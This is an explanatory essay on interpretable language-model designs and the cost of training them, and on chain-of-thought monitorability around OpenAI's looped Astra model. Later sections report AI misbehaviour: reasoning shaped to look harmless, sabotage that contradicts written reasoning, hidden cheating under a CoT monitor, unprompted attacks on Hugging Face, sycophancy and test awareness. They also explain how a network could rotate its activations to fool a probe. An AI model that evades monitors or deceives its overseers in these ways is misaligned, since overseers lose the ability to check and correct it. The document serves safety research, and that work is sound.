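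Premise 3 also has exceptions, because developers don't always choose the model that performs best. If a law required every developer to meet the same standard of transparency, none would lose customers to a less transparent rival where the law applied. Developers could also agree on such a standard among themselves. Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes them, each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Under a rule like that, a model that is easier to understand could be allowed to go further, so readability would become a competitive advantage.

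So far this is only a proposal, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that limits on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has its own alignment problems.

A developer far ahead of its rivals could also use a less efficient design without falling behind. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* makes this point about microscopes, saying that the leading coalition might be able to stick with them "for quite some time" if its lead were large enough. Based on the rough estimates in the table above, a developer using a transparent model would need a lead of nearly three years for a hundredfold efficiency penalty, and about 17 months for a tenfold one. Some critics of the field think developers should accept the penalty even without a lead.

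The conclusion can fail even if all three premises are true, because people may still learn about the models they deploy by studying a transparent model that nobody deploys. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3 and use the circuits they find in it to guide investigations of frontier models. They also have preliminary results in which sparse models help explain an existing dense one. How much this approach helps depends on whether sparse and dense networks solve problems in similar ways, and the evidence that different networks learn the same circuits is mixed.

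### Does the lesson count against reading networks by hand?

Sutton also called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and urged researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His advice was about what to build into AI systems, but if trained networks are this complex, anyone who hopes to turn them into readable source code will struggle too. A researcher who cites the bitter lesson against transparent models should explain why it doesn't also apply to studying neurons one at a time.

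The early circuits work looks a lot like the approach that lost at chess. Experts spent long hours on a few circuits, guided by their own ideas of what a curve or a car looks like, while developers kept training larger networks. Sparse autoencoders are closer to what Sutton recommends, since training finds the features and researchers with more compute can look for more of them. Sutton says the search for good approximations to a complex world should be "by our methods, not by us". He doesn't apply this to interpretability, but the natural extension is automated interpretability, in which AI systems label features, trace circuits and test the resulting explanations.

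Chess is easier to automate than explanation, though, because wins and losses measure how well a program plays. Explanations have no such score, and an automated search for ones that look good may well find ones that aren't faithful. People also have to be able to understand and use an explanation, whereas the program that beat Kasparov could win without anyone understanding it.

Researchers could also automate the design of transparent models by having a computer search for architectures that have both low loss and readable circuits. Gao and colleagues already have one way to measure readability. For each of a set of simple tasks, they remove as much of the model as they can while it still does the task, then measure how much is left. But they chose the tasks by hand, so an automated search might produce a model whose circuits are readable only for those tasks.

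## What does it cost to train a language model that people can read?

Few teams have trained readable language models and compared them with ordinary ones. In one of the first comparisons, *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic looked for an architecture that would be easier to reverse-engineer without performing worse. A large model already cost millions of dollars to train, and they thought asking a company to spend millions more for the same performance would be "a tough sell", however readable the result.

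### Giving features their own neurons

The team replaced the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total into its activation. ReLU treats every neuron separately. In a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, each neuron's activation also depends on the other neurons in its layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of totals for the layer. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its share. With four neurons, the results are roughly these:

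| Totals | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature represented by a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size, so spreading features out becomes less useful.

In early experiments this made neurons much easier to read, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. To match an ordinary model's performance, a developer would need about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters. If compute rose in proportion, even doubling the parameters would delay the developer by only five or six months at the growth rates in the previous section.

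The team then added a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, after each SoLU. This seemed to solve the problem without a significant drawback. Models of up to 50 billion parameters did as well as ordinary models whose size was within 5% of theirs, and training slowed by less than 1%.

Some of the researchers measured readability by looking at passages of text on which a neuron fired strongly. They spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

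The solution probably had a drawback, however. LayerNorm enlarges a layer's activations when they are all small, so a feature that SoLU has shrunk can return to full size whenever nothing stronger is active. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Far more of its weak activations were unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU had made some features easier to read but may have hidden others, which would be harder to find than in an ordinary model.

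The researchers later became more pessimistic about their readability test too, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several others when it fires weakly. Performance recovered once the network could overlap features again, so 30–50% is probably a better estimate of the loss from discouraging superposition this way.

### One weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code, and each training step had two parts:

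1. The training algorithm adjusted all the weights as usual.
2. In each weight matrix, the program kept a fixed number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.

The team began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could return if a later adjustment made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At that rate, two layers of 1,000 neurons would have about 1,000 connections between them instead of a million, or one per neuron on average. The team also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

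To test whether this made the models more readable, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because different code follows in each case.

For each task, they pruned the model down to the nodes it needed. A node is a neuron or an individual channel through which layers read and write, and an edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. The pruning program switches a node off by mean ablation, which freezes it at its average activation over the training data. The program searches for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

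The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models with a similar pretraining loss. When the team switched off only a task's circuit, the model did very badly at that task.

Allowing more nonzero weights made a model more capable but harder to read. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both capability and readability, but a wider network takes more compute to train.

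### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. Suppose that the code contains an opening bracket and a double quotation mark, followed by some text. The model works out how to close the string as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron fires on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
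2. At the end of the string, an attention head searches the earlier positions for the one where the first neuron fired.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

The main parts of this circuit have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of those edges. Because there are so few connections to follow, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

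The researchers are less optimistic about a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 edges. They chose three circuits that looked simple and traced them by hand, which took about a day for each.

The bracket circuit led to a useful prediction. The model estimates how deeply nested the current list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close one bracket too few. The model made this mistake even before pruning. Dense models of similar ability made it too, so studying a readable model that nobody would deploy revealed a weakness in ordinary ones.

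### Why zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, for both training and use. This is partly because the hardware can't efficiently skip multiplications by zero.

AI chips are fast because they fetch numbers in solid blocks and multiply whole blocks at once in special units. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else on the chip. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so a developer can either give the special units blocks that are mostly zeros or use the slower rest of the chip.

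Training requires further computation because the program has to calculate an adjustment for every weight, including those at zero, before it can select which to keep. The network also becomes sparse gradually, so for much of training it has many more connections than it will end up with.

Gao and colleagues think the software and the training method could be improved a lot, but that sparse models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency. A chip that can connect any number to any other needs room for the wiring, which leaves less for arithmetic. By the formula in the previous section, needing 100 to 1,000 times as much compute means a delay of roughly three to five years. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques are becoming efficient enough.

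The team also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Even in the models they trained, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also did other things, especially in the harder tasks. The researchers had good reason to want a smaller number, so their result is credible support for the competitiveness argument against this particular kind of transparency.

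### A bridge back to the dense model

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside bridges that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Training aims for a calculation that starts in either model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other to give almost the same prediction as the dense model alone.

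The team tried this on two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense. In the sparse model, they found a channel that recorded which kind of quotation mark had opened a string. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, calculated how the sparse model's channel would differ if the mark were single, and used the bridge to apply that difference to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

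Using bridges is post-hoc interpretability again, since the sparse model serves only to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. As with other post-hoc methods, the explanation may be unfaithful, because the sparse model could imitate the dense one while working differently inside.

There is some evidence that sparse and dense models are alike. The tokens that sparse models find hard to predict are largely the ones that dense models find hard, and the match is about as close as between two dense models trained from different random starts. But this comparison covers only the models' outputs, and two models can make the same errors for different reasons.

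Training a bridged model of an entire frontier system would still cost far too much, so Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow area that matters for safety, such as deception or refusals.

### Did pruning find the real circuits?

Circuits from the sparse models themselves may also be unfaithful, meaning that they may not show what the full model is doing. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models' circuits looked interpretable and again tended to be smaller than a dense model's, although this advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful and found four reasons to doubt it.

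One test used a nonsense task in which the correct word after a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods" was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the sensible version of the task, which used "she" and "he". So pruning can assemble a working circuit from parts that the model doesn't use in that way.

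Drori also found that circuits could leave out an important step. One attention head attended mainly to the person's name in the full model but to every word equally in the pruned one. The circuit made up for this by keeping only channels that respond to names. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

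The last test is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour. The model had to supply the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model using only sentences about a man and a woman. On these, a circuit can succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model must have been matching the first name's gender, because it was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

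Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Drori acknowledged that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but said it would also have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". A reply under the post, apparently from someone who had worked on the OpenAI paper, praised the evidence that nodes change their roles but expressed surprise at the effect of setting nodes to zero, because "in our experiments we generally found the opposite".

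Another commenter had seen similar problems with a different method. A program that can switch off any nodes can pick ones whose effects cancel out and so produce almost any result. The commenter proposed adding an opponent that switches back on the discarded nodes that do the most damage. A circuit that still works after this is less likely to depend on effects that happen to cancel out.

Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of the point, writing that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. Their bracket circuit has stronger support than most, since it correctly predicted a mistake by the full model.

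Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method and reveal little about whether sparse training works. But the sixteenfold difference in circuit size depends on pruning, and nobody knows how much of it would remain with a more faithful method.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid this problem by removing a single weight and leaving the rest of the model intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* for a sample of the nonzero weights in four models. For each weight, they recorded where in a body of text removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

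To score a guess, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function predicted it would matter. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it at the predicted places undoes 0.0008 of that increase. The guess then recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring the weight everywhere else undoes only 10%, the guess is also specific. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so this guess gets 80% and passes the 75% threshold. A function that covers more than half of the text fails automatically, because otherwise a function that predicted the weight always matters would recover the whole effect.

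The researchers then tested each winning guess on text that hadn't been used to write it:

| Model | Weights explained on one new sample | Weights explained reliably across ten more |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense public model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter, which is good evidence that sparse training has a real effect. The difference also held when other language models wrote the guesses. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strict test.

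One neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the functions suggest that some are for single digits and others are for numbers of two or three digits.

Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strict test. Some of them may have a clear role that the functions can't express, since most functions depend only on one token or its immediate neighbours and can't easily capture meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also explain only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to dense models, whose features may be readable along directions that don't line up with individual weights.

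### Steerling-8B

The other large attempt restricts what happens just before the output and leaves most of the network unrestricted. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company calls it the first inherently interpretable language model. It appears to be the largest such model so far, though DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters.

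Before turning its final list of numbers into token scores, Steerling rebuilds the list from three parts: about 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs named in advance, about 100,000 that were discovered during training, and a remainder. Each concept has its own direction, and the model computes how strongly to activate it. The last step only multiplies and adds, so every score is an exact sum of contributions. In an invented example, a score of 5 for the word "court" consists of 3 from a concept called "legal proceedings", 1.5 from a discovered concept and 0.5 from the remainder. Users can turn a concept up or down without retraining the model.

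This is a concept bottleneck with a side channel. Getting the labels was the hard part. Guide Labs built a system that extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents, merged them into the named concepts, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*).

Guide Labs measured Steerling's performance itself. In February 2026 it reported that Steerling had a higher average score than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on seven benchmarks, with less training compute than either. In August, Madsen and colleagues reported that Steerling came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

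These comparisons don't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the other models had different training data. LLaMA2-7B dates from 2023, and Patel and Han's work suggests that newer data alone can make up for a good deal of compute. Better data could therefore be masking a loss in performance caused by the concepts.

In a more controlled experiment, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module, using the same data and the same compute budgets, which spanned a factor of about 1,000. The module didn't hurt performance more as scale increased. If anything, the models with the module improved faster with more compute, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the module handicapping the smallest models most. The list of concepts stays the same length however big the model is, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model built around a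 10-million-parameter transformer, about 4% in Steerling and, by their estimate, less than 1% in frontier models.

The predicted loss for Steerling, based on the small models, was 2.61, but its actual loss was somewhat worse, at 2.72. Even so, these results don't suggest a penalty near a hundredfold. The formula for training compute leaves out the work of labelling a trillion tokens, but a developer could reuse the labels for later models.

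Steerling is cheap to train mainly because so little of it is transparent. The concepts sit between the transformer and the output, but the transformer, which has about 96% of the parameters, is still a dense network. A user can see that "legal proceedings" raised the score of "court", but not how the model detected that concept in the text. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". Gao and colleagues wanted to explain every step, and their models cost far more to train.

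Steerling's concepts also don't make the model fully readable. Guide Labs found that more than 84% of the contribution to its output came through concepts, and that removing the rest did little harm on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, which nobody named in advance and someone still has to interpret.

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This resembles Olah's early warning about training models to look good in researchers' tools. Taken literally, the objection seems mistaken, because the output scores are sums that include the concepts, so changing a concept changes the scores.

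A concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender, which would affect the output under a misleading name. Researchers call this concept leakage. To limit it, Guide Labs replaced the model's own guesses with the correct labels during training, always at first and less often later.

Madsen and colleagues checked some of the labels by having a language model compare each one with the words its concept promotes most. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is a perfect match, Steerling's concepts averaged 3.77. That suggests most of the labels are roughly right, but if a concept has a second meaning, it might not show up among the top words.

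## Can safety researchers change how frontier models are built?

Even if a readable design cost almost nothing extra, a frontier developer would still have to choose it. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers assume that this choice isn't theirs to make. The assumption is hard to check because developers rarely explain how they choose an architecture. The most informative recent case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

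### Why OpenAI put a loop in Astra

Part of Astra is a looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer passes each token through every layer once, while a looped one passes it through the same block of layers several times before producing the next token. A 32-layer model that runs all its layers twice performs as many steps in a row as a 64-layer model, with about half as many weights.

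Looped transformers are attractive because they can be more efficient. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, writes that they have matched ordinary transformers in studies with 50% to 90% less computing power. Business customers had been complaining about the cost of frontier models, so a saving of that size would matter a lot. The saving may be smaller in practice. A commenter under the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* understood the main advantage of one recent looped model to be a speed gain of about 30%. Kahn also mentions that rivals find it harder to copy a model's reasoning if part of it never appears as text.

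Safety had some influence on the design. OpenAI said publicly that it limited the looping to keep Astra's written reasoning legible, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended the decision. But it isn't publicly known who proposed the limit, who could have vetoed the loop, or whether anyone consulted the interpretability team. The people responsible for cost and capability probably choose the architecture while safety researchers advise them, but this is only an inference.

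### Inside and outside the companies

Interpretability researchers at a developer can run experiments on more transparent designs, as the teams behind Softmax Linear Units and the weight-sparse models did, but that doesn't mean the designs will reach a product. People outside Anthropic can't easily tell whether its current models use anything from its work on Softmax Linear Units. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item on the release of Claude Mythos 5, lists the model's architecture, parameter count and training methods as undisclosed.

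Outsiders can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4, record its activations, change its weights and train it further. With closed models, they often have to guess even at the basic design. The public learned about Astra's loop from a leak to The Information, a technology publication. Pachocki then stated that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this that Astra runs its loop three or four times. If one pass is half as deep as GPT-4 and the whole computation is twice as deep as GPT-4, the model makes four passes.

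*Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the model's release, quotes Dean Ball's complaint that people were settling technical questions on social media with almost no solid information. That is a poor basis for influencing how models are built. Ball wants laws under which independent experts examine developers' architectural decisions and report to the government and the public. Pachocki has also called for mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors or public bodies. Either arrangement could give outsiders a say they don't have now.

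### The models that people already use

Another reason to study ordinary networks applies even to researchers who could change the architecture. Somebody has to check the models in use, because those are the ones that may cause harm, and a method that works only on specially built models can't be used to check them.

In July 2026, for example, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. Investigators needed to know what those particular models had done, and they would have learned little from a transparent model in a laboratory. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct the events.

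Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the best-known version of this case in April 2025. *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Amodei argues that questioning a model isn't enough, because a deceptive model would give misleading answers. He wants developers to be able to give a finished model the equivalent of a brain scan, which would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. They would then train the model further to fix any problems and scan it again.

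Anthropic was far from having such a scan. By Amodei's account, the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. It had also run an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

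The strength of the argument against transparent designs depends on which of these dates is right. If the dangerous models arrive by 2027, researchers will have little time to develop a new architecture, scale it up and persuade a developer to adopt it. If reliable scans take until the 2030s, the models researchers will scan don't exist yet, and developers could still build them differently. In either case, the argument shows that some researchers must study the models in use, but it doesn't establish what share of them should.

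Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that developers choose the basic architecture, but he doesn't propose changing it. He wants more interpretability research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. The controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and they could use part of that time to improve interpretability. If compute grows fivefold a year, the same lead would let them use a design 5 to 25 times less efficient without falling behind. Softmax Linear Units reduce efficiency by much less than that, but weight sparsity reduces it by more.

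By late 2026 Anthropic was auditing models with interpretability tools, which give a partial view of a model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used the tools to review test transcripts, looking for internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and acted on that belief. The audit found fairly clear signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Still, the company could run this check on the model it was about to sell, which meets the requirement set out in the argument from deployment.

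### A modest request

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, is mostly in ordinary language, so a person or another AI model can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. It isn't a complete record of the computation, but it is far easier to read than activations.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to consider how their decisions, including those about architecture, would affect chain-of-thought monitoring. The request is a good test of safety researchers' influence because it was modest, requiring developers only to keep something they already had and found useful. The people who signed included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of them senior.

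Fourteen months later, OpenAI released Astra, a model with a loop. Each pass through the loop sends its results to the next as lists of numbers instead of text, so more of the reasoning happens where monitors can't read it. *Astra is hard to monitor* recounts that The Information pointed out that the 2025 statement had cited a paper describing a technique like Astra's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

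Pachocki's statement about depth calmed many critics. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the request, had by then joined OpenAI and said the day a frontier model with unmonitorable recurrence arrives "is not today". OpenAI had apparently taken the request into account and used the technique sparingly.

However, a factor of two in depth may matter more than it seems. Researchers sometimes measure the longest task, in human working time, that a model can do without writing any reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that this time doubles whenever the number of layers grows 1.3-fold. Doubling the layers would then multiply it by 2^(log 2 / log 1.3), or about six. The estimate is uncertain, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. We also don't know how deep OpenAI's previous model was, so this isn't a measurement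 of Astra. But Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, reports that specialists in circuit complexity think a limit on depth has to be very low to constrain a model much, which fits the estimate.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also worried that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of passes later. The same post includes an AI-written summary of the research literature. According to that summary, one model with 3.5 billion parameters used an average of 32 passes in training and up to 64 afterwards, while the largest published model, with 20 billion parameters, used two. A few passes may therefore be most efficient for now, in which case developers would have little reason to add more. Nobody has published a test of this at frontier scale.

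### What happened to monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall in monitorability. In the tests, Astra does a task, then a second model, the monitor, reads the record and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint affected Astra's answer. The score reflects both how often the monitor spots the behaviour and how often it correctly reports that there was none, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

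The monitor did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning when it could see only the chain of thought. This was mostly because Astra wrote less and often left out what the monitor needed. The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it could see only the model's actions. Astra was generally less monitorable when the monitor could see both, as OpenAI's production system does.

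OpenAI also tests whether a model can follow instructions about the form of its own reasoning. A model that can do this might also make its reasoning look harmless, so developers want a low score. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when informed that someone was monitoring them.

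OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes, including the loop, the obvious candidate, don't explain the increase in control. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. As it grew, Astra also got better at doing tasks without written reasoning. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of the tasks Astra could do this way had risen about tenfold, though Astra may have seen some of the test questions in training.

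*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability is probably not the whole explanation, because the decline was larger than past trends would suggest. Other possible causes are changes in the training data, accidental pressure on the chain of thought, and the loop itself. Only OpenAI can run the experiments that would distinguish between these causes.

If OpenAI is right, monitorability was lost because the company made the model smarter and trained it for longer, so its restraint over architecture couldn't have prevented the loss. Safety researchers would then need influence over all of training, which is much more than they asked for in 2025.

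OpenAI promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it hasn't said where the limit is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, since other developers may go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers fairly soon. If customers refuse to rely on agents that nobody can check, these developers would have a commercial reason to preserve monitorability.

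Anthropic, by contrast, has several times accidentally let its training put pressure on the chain of thought, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains. A model can respond to such pressure by writing acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic relied little on monitorability in its risk assessment, so preserving it wasn't a top priority.

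Claude models had also been better than OpenAI's at controlling their reasoning until Astra caught up. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes tests in which Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in the Mythos series, had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage. When it continued the sabotage, its actions contradicted its written reasoning much more often than those of other Claude models did.

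These developments make interpreting activations more important, because researchers may need a substitute for the chain of thought. Researchers disagree about whether one is close. One OpenAI employee predicted that within a year, monitors based on a model's internals would be at least as good as monitors that read its chain of thought. Greenblatt replied that this might happen only because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability.

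### Changing the training instead

Researchers can also try to influence what a network learns without changing its architecture. Goodfire, an interpretability company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in early 2026, calls its version of this "intentional design". It resembles the deliberate design that Olah hoped for in 2019. Goodfire's earlier essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* compared ordinary training to pouring fertilizer on a tree and letting it grow wild, and the company's own aim to growing a bonsai.

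The essay's main example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it flatter users excessively. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed beforehand that the model felt "off", but they had no tool to diagnose the problem. Goodfire wants developers to be able to trace such a change to particular parts of the model and to the training data responsible, and then correct it.

Its first demonstration tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, outlines the method. It relies on a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations and estimates whether some property is present:

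1. Researchers train the probe to recognize activations that accompany hallucinations.
2. They keep a frozen copy of the model, whose weights never change.
3. The model in training writes an answer, and the probe looks for signs of hallucination in the frozen copy's activations on that answer.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers in which the probe finds fewer such signs.

Goodfire also uses the probe after training, to steer the model while it answers.

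The frozen copy is meant to address a serious objection to rewarding a model for satisfying a probe. The model can earn the reward by hallucinating less, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the hallucinations. Training favours whichever is easier. In the second case, developers would have a model that only appears honest and a probe that can no longer warn them. OpenAI had already seen something similar when a model it trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its cheating.

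The colour network shows how easily this could happen. It represents green as (−0.5, 0.87), and a probe for green multiplies the activations by those numbers and adds the results. When green is on, the probe reads 1. Suppose training penalizes this reading. The network can rotate all its colours by a quarter turn, which moves green to (−0.87, −0.5). The probe then reads (−0.5 × −0.87) + (0.87 × −0.5) = 0. If the next layer's weights rotate in the same way, the network still detects green as well as before.

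The rotation doesn't help the model when the probe reads only a frozen copy, because the copy still represents green in the old way. The model can change the probe's reading only by changing what it writes, and the hope is that the easiest way to do that is to write fewer false statements. It could still learn phrasings that the copy fails to recognize as hallucinations, so the method makes evading the probe harder but doesn't rule it out. A likely advantage is that training puts no direct pressure on the new model's own activations, so a separate probe on those activations should remain a fairly reliable check.

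McGrath's general principle is to avoid fighting backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change each weight to improve the training score. A large network can change in so many ways that training will probably get around any barrier. McGrath recommends instead arranging the training so that the behaviour researchers want is also the easiest to learn. Balsam and McGrath accept that "paranoia is a way of life" in this field, and that developers probably shouldn't use such techniques on frontier models yet. But they think AI is advancing too fast for researchers to leave any promising approach unexplored.

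Intentional design also depends on post-hoc work. Language models often arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle. A researcher who has found the whole circle could try to correct the model's behaviour on all seven days together, while one who knows only the feature for Monday might correct that day and have to wait for Tuesday to come up in the training data. McGrath therefore wants explanations that cover whole families of related concepts, rather than the list of separate features that a sparse autoencoder would give.

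### Choosing where a network stores what it learns

Gradient routing is a more direct way to shape a network during training. Normally, every training example can adjust every weight. With gradient routing, researchers decide which weights each kind of example may adjust. For one weight, the rule is

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient × mask

The gradient measures how the training loss would change if the weight increased slightly. The mask is 1 if this example is allowed to adjust this weight and 0 otherwise.

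Suppose a developer reserves a small group of neurons for knowledge about dangerous viruses, and texts about such viruses update only the weights in that group. If one of these texts gives a weight of 0.40 a gradient of 2, and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls to 0.38 if it is in the reserved group and otherwise stays at 0.40. After training, the developer can delete the reserved neurons, which ideally removes the knowledge while the rest of the model still works.

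This may be compatible with McGrath's rule, even though it prevents most of the network from learning about viruses. The model can still get better at predicting texts about them by using the reserved neurons, so training is less likely to bypass the restriction.

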